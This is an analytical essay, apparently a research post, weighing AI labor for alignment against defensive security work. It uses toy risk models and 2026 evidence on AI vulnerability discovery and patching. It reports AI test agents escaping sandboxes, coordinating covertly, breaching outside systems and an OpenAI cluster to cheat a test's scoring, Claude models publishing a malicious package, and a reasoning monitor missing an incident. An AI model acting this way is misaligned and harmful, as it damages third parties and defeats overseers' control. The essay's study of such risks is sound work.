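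That is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's general index. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 also worked to improve the same audit score that the researchers reported, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so a model could score well and still have other faults.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, looked more directly at weak supervision. In it, AI agents searched for ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's judgments. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached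 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

One of the leading methods then produced no significant gain when Wen and colleagues tried it on a full-sized Anthropic model. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. The supervising model was weaker than its student, but both were far smaller than the AI doing the research. The evaluators had the correct answers throughout, which people overseeing a superintelligence would not have.

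The results therefore provide little evidence about systems more capable than their overseers. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that public tests or automated audits can measure, and they didn't check whether the improvements last through heavy training on other tasks. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then removed "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". They also expect progress to slow where a failure appears only after days of independent work, because each test would take so long. Alignment could then fall behind capabilities, which are easier to measure.

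AI may already be good at improving a score but not yet at deciding what the score should measure or whether someone has gamed it. That would reconcile two findings about human guidance that seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas didn't help the AI once the tests existed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied how AI agents create the tests themselves, and found that humans still played a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found current agents inadequate at locating where an AI had cheated.

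Putting alignment first might take more expert attention than computing time away from defensive work. For alignment failures that people can measure, a few thousand dollars of AI labor already buys a lot of progress, and computing power doesn't appear to be the main constraint. Wen and colleagues say the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. The harder part of alignment needs people who can tell whether a convincing result is correct.

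## Whether the arguments assume that misuse or disruption comes before misalignment

People who argue for spending AI research labor on defense may mean that some of the labor should go to defense, that the earliest labor should, or that most of it should. A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. For example, someone could want the first month of AI labor to go entirely to securing software and nearly all the labor of the next four years to go to alignment.

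How to spend the earliest AI research labor depends heavily on whether misuse and disruption become dangerous before misaligned AI does, but how much labor defense should get overall depends on this much less.

### A model without timing

A simple illustrative model, which none of the writers discussed so far uses, shows why. Let *m* be the chance of a catastrophe from misuse or disruption and *a* the chance of one from misalignment. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*). This chance is the same whichever danger comes first, because society has to survive both.

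Suppose *m* is 0.10 and *a* is 0.20, so the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. AI systems then supply one block of research labor, and someone has to decide how to use it.

| Use of the block | *m* | *a* | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.720 |
| Alignment | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.774 |
| Defense that works only against misuse and disruption | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.760 |
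| Defense that also hinders a misaligned AI | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.779 |

Alignment is the better choice if the defenses do nothing against a misaligned AI, and defense is slightly better if the defenses also lower *a* by 0.02. The two uses are equally good when the reduction is about 0.015. Demski warned that the AI systems building the defenses might sabotage them, and alignment becomes the better choice if sabotage removes more than about 26 percent of the 0.02 reduction.

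Diminishing returns on alignment work are enough to justify some defensive work. If each alignment block does half as much as the one before, the second cuts *a* by 0.03. After one alignment block, using the next for defense raises survival from 0.774 to 0.817, even with no side benefit, compared with 0.801 if it is used for alignment.

The model gives little support for spending most of the labor on defense. If each defensive block halves the remaining misuse risk, the best split of five blocks is three for alignment and two for defense, which gives a survival chance of 0.882. Two for alignment and three for defense gives 0.879, a difference too small to matter when the inputs are invented. The right overall share depends on how large each risk is and how quickly returns to each kind of work diminish, and nobody has good measurements of either.

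### When the labor arrives in installments

Order starts to matter when some of the labor arrives after one of the dangers. Suppose one block of labor is available now and four more arrive later. Successive blocks spent on alignment cut *a* by 0.06, 0.03, 0.015, 0.0075 and 0.00375. For simplicity, the defenses have no side benefit.

If misuse comes first, the four later blocks arrive too late to help against it, so they all go to alignment. On their own, they lower *a* to 0.0875. Using the early block for defense raises survival from 0.821 to 0.867, a gain of about 0.046. Using it for alignment lowers *a* only to about 0.084 and raises survival by 0.003, because the other four blocks already do nearly all of the useful alignment work.

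If misalignment comes first, the early block gains 0.054 if spent on alignment and 0.04 if spent on defense, assuming that nobody works on misuse later. But in this case, defense against misuse can be done later. If the four later blocks all go to defense, and each halves the remaining misuse risk, spending the early block on defense too adds almost nothing.

| Danger that comes first | Use of the four later blocks | Gain from early defense | Gain from early alignment |
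| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse or disruption | Alignment | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| Misalignment | Neither | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Misalignment | Defense | 0.003 | 0.060 |

The earliest labor should therefore go to the danger that arrives first, unless early work also changes what later labor can do. When misuse comes first, all the early labor goes to defense but alignment still gets four-fifths of the total, so an argument for working on defense first doesn't show that defense should get most of the labor.

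If misalignment comes first, early defense is still a worse choice than alignment work, even with the side benefit restored. Protection against criminals can come later, so only the part of the defensive work that hinders a misaligned AI is urgent. That part lowers *a* by 0.02, while the same block spent on alignment lowers it by 0.06.

In the model, every catastrophe is equally bad, although people might recover from an engineered pandemic and could not, by definition, recover from an AI takeover. If people would recover from half of the misuse catastrophes and a planner counts only permanent ones, early defense in the misuse-first case would gain about 0.023 instead of 0.046. That is still far more than the gain from early alignment labor, because later labor can do nearly all the alignment work.

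### If alignment cannot wait

That last assumption is the weak point. Alignment research might require slow experiments that each depend on the one before. It might also require more careful human judgment than people could supply if the work were left until late and rushed. People who would put alignment first also argue that early alignment work might be what makes later AI labor trustworthy.

In the model, all three possibilities mean that the later blocks accomplish less if people skip the early alignment work. At full strength, four later blocks cut *a* by 0.1125. When misuse comes first, early defense remains the better choice as long as those blocks still cut *a* by at least 0.068, about 60 percent of their full effect. Below that, the early block should go to alignment. If the later blocks lose half their effect, for example, survival is 0.813 after early defense and 0.825 after early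 alignment.

Nobody knows how large the loss would be, and it probably varies with the kind of alignment work. Given the results of Chen and colleagues, work on reducing failures that people can already measure looks fairly easy to postpone. Work on deciding what to measure would be harder to catch up on.

The early labor could be divided by type. If misuse comes first, most of the early computing time could go to defense while alignment specialists work on questions that computing power does not answer. The specialists would still need some computing time for experiments, but a real company would face a less severe trade-off than the model's choice between two uses of one block of labor.

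A company can also take labor for defense from a third use, making its products more capable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Staffing defense this way takes much less labor away from alignment.

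### What each version of the argument assumes

The defensive arguments differ in how much they depend on order.

| Version | What it needs to be true about order |
| --- | --- |
| Buterin's 2023 essay | Superintelligent AI arrives late enough for society to build defenses |
| *My response to AI 2027* | Defenses are in place before a misaligned AI attacks; misuse need not come first |
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | Each tool arrives in time for its own danger; no single order for all dangers |
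| Bernardi and colleagues | Nothing general, since they consider one capability at a time |
| Toner | Misuse becomes dangerous before any AI takeover |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Nothing, because they don't expect AI takeover to be the main danger |

Toner's version depends on misuse coming first because she leaves takeover out of her argument. If misaligned AI could take over before dangerous capabilities had spread to criminals, having a period to prepare against criminals would not be a reason to give defense the earliest labor. Her proposals would still be worth some labor, for the same reason that a second block goes to defense in the model.

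Kapoor and Narayanan treat *a* as small, so their position does not depend on the order. With *a* at 0.02 instead of 0.20, even an alignment block that removed the whole risk would raise survival by only 0.018, while the defensive block would raise it by 0.049. They disagree with Kokotajlo about the size of the risk, so evidence about dates would not settle the disagreement.

Buterin's 2025 essay comes closest to defending early defensive work whichever danger comes first, because the opponent he imagines is already a misaligned AI. He treats the leading AI's power relative to everyone else as something people can change. But he calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as though they were near certain. His arguments depend heavily on the claim that protection against people also works against AI.

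### Whether one defense stops both a criminal and an AI

A criminal and a misaligned AI may need to get past the same defenses. If so, a planner can fund those defenses without knowing which threat will come first. In the model, this overlap is the side benefit. Buterin adds that much of the technology for securing computer hardware would also help countries verify a treaty on the most advanced chips. Work on secure hardware could then help to delay the danger as well as resist it.

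An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about the overlap. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that assesses AI systems, roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

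Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but it could not tell which model was involved. It had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. Those steps would have made just as much sense if a criminal gang had been running the agents.

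Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models used basic techniques and did not exploit complex flaws. Ordinary protection against criminals would therefore have helped here too. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

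In one of these incidents, a defense against criminals limited the harm done by an AI, an attacker its builders probably never had in mind. A Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, including one that belonged to a security company.

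Protections against misuse and misalignment overlap less inside an AI company. Security that keeps intruders out does little against an AI agent that starts on the inside, and Anthropic now plans for its own models breaking out as well as for outsiders using AI to break in. It admitted that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

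Some of the most useful protections against misaligned AI do nothing against a criminal using his own computer. For example, OpenAI can monitor the written reasoning its models produce as they work. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring, which was not running on the tests involved, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

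Monitoring of this kind can itself fail. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor missed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also an AI system, concluded from this that nobody was being harmed. In Anthropic's tests, however, its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

A measure against misuse can hinder defense against an AI. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It says AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days.

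The shared-route claim is therefore well supported for ordinary security at ordinary organizations. It is weaker for AI developers, because a misaligned AI there would start with access that few criminals have. How well a defensive program protects against both criminals and misaligned AI depends on which systems it secures. Securing a hospital's network would protect less against takeover than securing the machines on which AI agents run.

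### Whether an attacker needs only one undefended route

Closing a shared route may achieve little if the attacker has time to find another that is still open. This objection applies to human attackers too, but it is more serious for an AI that can run many copies of itself and try many routes at once.

The OpenAI incident supports it. In early July, OpenAI responded to trouble with an internal service by blocking a known weakness, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the service. The rebuild also wiped an earlier message board. By July 8, the agents had regained internet access and set up another board. They then entered systems at outside companies, and on July 19 they gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

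The number of agents made it easier to find new routes. METR found that they divided up the work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A lone agent may give up when it is blocked, but hundreds of agents that share what they learn can avoid routes that have already failed and try others.

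An attacker that doesn't care which system it enters also has the advantage of needing only one to be insecure. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and eventually broke into one company's application. If 999 of every 1,000 systems were secure and their weaknesses were independent, the chance that all 9,000 were secure would be only about 1 in 8,000. Better average security therefore does little to stop an AI that only needs to find some machine where it can run a copy of itself.

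Taking over the world would require far more than entering one company's system. A large attack usually needs several successive steps, and the defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time. An attacker can improve these odds by finding alternative routes, so the defender benefits from adding steps to every route.

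Extra layers of protection help only if someone acts on their alerts. OpenAI had several chances to interrupt its agents. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July trouble didn't know how significant this was. The alert that led to a full investigation came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had largely ended.

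To test how much this objection matters in the model, suppose the 0.20 chance of catastrophe from misalignment consists of four equally likely routes of 0.05 each. Closing one would lower *a* by 0.05 if the AI never switched to another, and by nothing if it always switched successfully. The assumed side benefit of 0.02 therefore means that a blocked AI fails to find another route 40 percent of the time. In the version without timing, defense stays ahead of alignment if that figure is at least about 30 percent. The incidents suggest that large groups of agents are good at finding other routes into computer systems, so a planner should not count on a large side benefit from closing just one.

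However, neither company's agents were attempting a takeover. OpenAI's agents aimed to pass a test and spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never put in place. Some refused to join the attack, and one declined on the message board to take part in what it called unethical hacking. Anthropic found no sign of its models coordinating, hiding their actions or pursuing goals beyond the assigned task. An AI seeking lasting control would probably be more careful and give defenders less to notice.

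### Whether the incidents show that misalignment comes first

The model mainly responsible for the OpenAI incident was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. Outsiders had no time to prepare after the capability appeared, because the developer's own agents misused it first. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns that people may then use those abilities deliberately. For this capability, misaligned agents caused harm before criminals could get the same model.

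The 2026 incidents do not show that misalignment will cause the first catastrophe. Criminals had already used weaker AI systems for years, and none of the incidents came close to threatening society as a whole. The order of small incidents is weak evidence of the order of large ones, which may depend on quite different abilities. Killing millions of people with a virus requires materials and a laboratory, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents needed only an internet connection.

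Deciding how far the Anthropic incidents were cases of misalignment also took time. On July 30, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure, because its models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. A later, more thorough assessment by the company found that the models had tended to misread or disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

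Anthropic tested that belief by going back to points in the record of the PyPI incident, changing the evidence the model saw and running it again. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, apart from a fourth that it had already discovered. That case dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

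Both security and alignment would have helped in Anthropic's four incidents. The company believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also thinks its models should behave well when such protection fails. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well this predicts behavior outside a simulation, but models that act this way 30 percent of the time would be a poor substitute for a properly sealed environment.

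### What forecasts leave undecided

Forecasts of when AI will become very capable don't settle whether an engineered pandemic or a takeover would come first, either. *AI 2027* has AI surpassing humans in 2027. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin noted that the length of tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, AI would be able to do a whole human career's work alone by the mid-2030s.

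More recent evidence favors the earlier dates. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in control. Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews.

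Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads the results as putting progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Based on a simple extrapolation, he thinks AI could be less than a year from improving itself without human help, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or an obstacle could appear.

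The early window still appeared to be open in the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The July judgment does not cover two more internal models that Anthropic finished training between August and October.

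Faster AI progress can change which danger comes first. Suppose that, at the old pace, the first AI that could take over arrives 12 months after the first AI that could help a small group start a pandemic. Open-weight models match the earlier AI after six months, and a group then needs three months to carry out an attack. The pandemic starts in month nine, three months before a takeover is possible. If frontier progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, a takeover is possible after about 6.3 months, so the danger from misalignment comes before the pandemic.

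This example assumes that open models still take six months to catch up. If their developers speed up by the same factor, the lag falls to about three months, and the pandemic and the takeover happen at almost the same time. But much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic involves unreleased models that other developers can't use, so the lag might not shrink that much. Misuse could also come earlier than in the example if someone steals a model or an employee abuses one, since neither requires an open release.

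To help divide the early labor, a forecast would need to give dates for particular dangerous abilities, their spread, and the defenses against them, not just a date for human-level AI. A planner needs the probability that misuse comes first. With the invented numbers above, the early block should go to defense if that probability is higher than about 57 percent, assuming that later labor can handle whichever danger remains. If later labor would do nothing about misuse, 25 percent would be enough. If a planner thinks the two orders are about equally likely, the choice therefore depends on which kind of work can safely wait.

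## Whether AI labor helps defenders more than attackers in software security

AI labor should be able to help sooner in software security than in most other kinds of defense, because nearly all the work happens on computers. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that if everyone has excellent tools for finding flaws, developers will run them automatically and find every flaw before they release a program. He calls this the "natural endgame equilibrium". Attackers using the same tools on the released program would then have no flaws left to find.

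Buterin accepts that an attacker who had such a tool before anyone else would find many flaws. He also expects some flaws to survive because it is hard to state exactly what people want a program to do. He expects others to remain in software that isn't critical to security, because companies will probably use cheaper programming to write more code rather than safer code. He thinks neither kind of flaw matters much for the systems that keep people alive, and he admits that he is more optimistic than mainstream experts.

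### Why investment can help attackers first

Defenders could eventually win but do badly before then. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and protecting something, changes when both sides invest more. They compare defense to walling off a border. A wall that covers half the border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the attacker goes through the gap.

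In one model of software security, more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The model counts "zero days", flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly every flaw and the attacker has fewer zero days.

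To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. The attacker then finds, on average, 100*q*(1 − *q*) flaws that the defender misses. The last column of the table assumes that the defender fixes in time only half of the flaws it finds.

| *q* | Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes every find | Usable if the defender fixes half |
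| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds in time, the attacker's advantage peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then disappears as both find more, as Buterin expects. If half the fixes come too late, the advantage never falls. Better tools on both sides therefore eventually help the defender only if it fixes, in time, more than half of the flaws it finds.

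Improving repair can therefore help a defender more than improving discovery. At *q* = 0.9, a defender who found every flaw but still fixed only half in time would cut the attacker's total from 49.5 to 45, while one who found no more flaws than before but fixed 90 percent of those found in time would cut it to about 17.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose *q* = 0.1 and an attacker has 10 flaws to use against every user of an undefended program. A defender then finds 10 flaws, including one the attacker already had, and publishes fixes for them all. Users who install the fixes now face 9 usable flaws, but users who don't face 19.

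Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear. They found that relaxing the first assumption helps the defender, and suggested that AI tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do.

There is some evidence that they were right. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging into remote machines, have seen other researchers independently find the same flaws that AI had found. In May 2026, two days before a hacking contest, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says five of the six Firefox entries were withdrawn as a result, which suggests that several contestants had been relying on the same flaw.

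But overlap helps the defender much less when repairs are slow. If *q* = 0.9 and the defender has fixed half of the flaws it found, even complete overlap lowers the attacker's total only from 49.5 to 45.

### What AI programs have found and fixed

The cleanest test was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA held in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code, without human help, for flaws that the organizers had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the whole final cost $359,000 in computing and model fees, or about $152 per successful task.

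The organizers planted the flaws, so they know how many the systems missed. Nobody knows this number for ordinary software. In the illustrative model, an attacker as good as the teams combined would still have about 27 usable flaws out of 100.

The systems also found 18 real flaws, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws but, according to CyberScoop, none of the C flaws. The sample is small, but the C result matters because much basic software, including most of the Linux operating system, is written in C.

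Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, looks for flaws in real software on a much larger scale. Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May those scans had produced 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 that the model rated as serious. They judged 1,587 of these to be real, including 1,094 that they also judged serious.

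Repair was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, and knew of patches for 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. By November 2 the number of possible flaws had reached 37,966, but Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger listed another 4,866 as reported but without a confirmed fix, so maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of reported flaws.

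The true share of findings that have been fixed may be higher. In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's own records and found that its dashboard listed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Many of the reports are also recent, and Anthropic may not hear about every repair. Still, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger between September and November and only 15 fixes.

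Garrity also found that Claude exaggerates how serious flaws are. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By November 6 he had examined 34, of which 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, from Schneier on Security, criticized the company for asking the public to trust its figures without releasing the details.

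OpenAI reports far more repairs for its Daybreak program but publishes less that outsiders can check. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that its Codex Security tool scanned over 30,000 codebases between March and June, and that people marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. Automatic checks put the number of fixed findings above 500,000. The report doesn't give the total number of findings or how many were serious, so outsiders can't calculate what share users fixed.

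Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak, tries to spare maintainers from sorting through reports. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding before reporting it and help write the fix. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 contributions that projects had accepted by June 22, though some added tests and tools rather than fixing flaws. Trail of Bits' public tally listed another 27 as pending.

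In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the kernel, or core, of Linux for flaws. Hackaday reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them. For 948, it produced a working attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or just under $1,300 per working attack. During the ten days of the run, other contributors patched just over 100 similar flaws. At that rate, developers would need about three months to patch the 948.

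Google has announced fewer finds from Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams. In August 2025 it announced a first batch of 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each flaw, and a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. A month earlier, Google said Big Sleep had helped it find a flaw in the SQLite database that attackers knew about and were about to use, so developers could fix it first. This is what defenders hope for, but the evidence about the attackers' plans comes only from Google.

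| Program | Found | Confirmed | Fixed | Cost | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 | $359,000, including work on real flaws | DARPA |
| Project Glasswing, to November 2026 | 37,966 | 1,587 of the 1,752 checked by May | 217 in the ledger | Not given | Anthropic, with outside reviewers |
| Daybreak, Codex Security, to June 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70,000 marked by people | Not given | OpenAI |
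| OpenAI's Linux scan, October 2026 | 2,300 | 1,700 | Not given | $1.2 million | OpenAI |
| Big Sleep, first batch | 20 | 20 | Not given | Not given | Google |

People fix flaws much faster when they own the code they are scanning. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150 and fixed them before release. Anthropic says users of its Claude Security tool, most of them companies working on their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and developers removed three within days of introducing them.

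Those cases look much like Buterin's end state. But the same companies depend on open-source code that very few people maintain. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year.

### From a patch to a protected machine

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Microsoft's monthly update fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, after more than 1,400 in October. Hackaday reports that the monthly average in 2025 was around 100. Somebody in each hospital or town council has to install these updates and deal with whatever they break.

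Attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability before a patch is released. The dates below come from Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) and Hackaday.

| Flaw in | Fix available | Known attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VMware vCenter, server management | November 2026 | Since early September |
| PHP, a language for websites | October 21 | First attempt October 17 |
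| Plex, a media server | Early August | Confirmed by October 20 |
| GitLab, code hosting (October 21 fix) | October 21 | None reported by early November |
| Linux networking | Mid-October | No mass attacks by early November |

These flaws made the news, so they don't show what delay is typical. But the Linux case shows how long a fix can take to reach users. Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable at the end of October, about two weeks after the kernel's developers released the fix.

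AI is also shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after a fix comes out. Google's security researchers found at least one criminal or state operation that turns new patches into working attacks without human involvement, according to Help Net Security. Google's Project Zero now treats the time between patch and attack as roughly zero. It has dropped the 30 days it used to give users to install a patch before publishing details of the flaw, Hackaday reports. It will also cut the time developers get to fix a flaw from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic will give developers 30 days to fix serious flaws from January 2027, because it expects other models to find the flaws its own model found.

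Shorter deadlines pressure developers to rush patches, and rushed patches cause damage of their own. An April 2026 update could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Experts and US officials told Reuters that rushed patches probably caused a string of outages at airlines, banks and other workplaces. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. A hospital that does so gets protection sooner but takes on the testing itself.

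The size of the backlog exaggerates the danger in one respect, because most of the flaws have no known attacks. VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly listed flaws in 2026 and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or 1.4 percent. Defenders can fix those first and leave many of the rest for later, whereas the illustrative model treats all flaws as equally useful to attackers. But until recently, someone skilled had to turn each flaw into a working attack by hand. OpenAI's model produced working attacks for more than half of the kernel flaws it reproduced, so the 1.4 percent may be a poor guide to what attackers will use once they have similar models.

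On this evidence, the next defensive AI labor should go to checking reports, writing and testing patches, and making updates safe enough to install automatically, rather than to more scanning. Some of this work still needs people. Anthropic said in October that its progress was limited by the number of people available to validate findings, and that it had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

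### What the same models can do for attackers

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Anthropic. By December, AISI had reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor could break into a hardened network, though the network had no human defenders.

OpenAI had already classified Astra on September 1 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. In the 2025 version of those rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI made this judgment itself, but it had a commercial reason to avoid the classification, which restricts who may use the model's full abilities.

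AISI's simulations measure only attack, and the AI Cyber Challenge measured only defense. OpenAI's Linux scan comes closer to measuring both. One run gave developers 1,700 flaws to repair and would have given an attacker 948 ways to take over a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, which a criminal group with a similar model might be able to afford. Defenders benefit if they run the scan first and finish the repairs before anyone else repeats it. They have some time because open-weight models trail the leading models by months. Hacktron found that leading models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed.

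Finding a way in is only part of an attack. Wiz, a cloud security company, found no attack in its own data that had exploited the PHP flaw successfully from start to finish, despite widespread attempts. Each target needed a slightly different attack. Measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, or isolating programs from one another, can limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. AI labor spent on these measures can therefore help even when defenders don't find a flaw before attackers do.

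### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification could let defenders avoid racing attackers to find flaws in some software. A programmer writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the code satisfies it for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. If the specification rules out an entire kind of flaw, and the proof and its assumptions hold, attackers will not find that kind of flaw in the code.

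The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C did what their specification required. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, proving the Linux kernel's more than 30 million lines correct would take about 69,000 person-years, and Linux would probably be harder per line because nobody designed it to be easy to prove.

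AI could change that. Proofs suit AI labor unusually well because a simple checking program can confirm each step, even if the system that wrote the proof is unreliable or deceptive. Human reviewers then need to understand the specification rather than the whole proof. This also answers Demski's worry that an untrustworthy AI might sabotage the defenses it builds, though only for the properties the specification covers.

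The checking program can have flaws. Trail of Bits has described a bug in Lean, a popular proof checker, that apparently allowed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A more common problem is that the specification leaves something out. In 2017 researchers broke the protection on most Wi-Fi networks, although others had proved its login procedure secure. The proof was sound, but it didn't cover a device installing the same encryption key twice. The seL4 proof likewise assumed that the processor worked as described. In 2018 researchers showed that common processors leaked secrets through the timing of their operations, which many software specifications don't mention.

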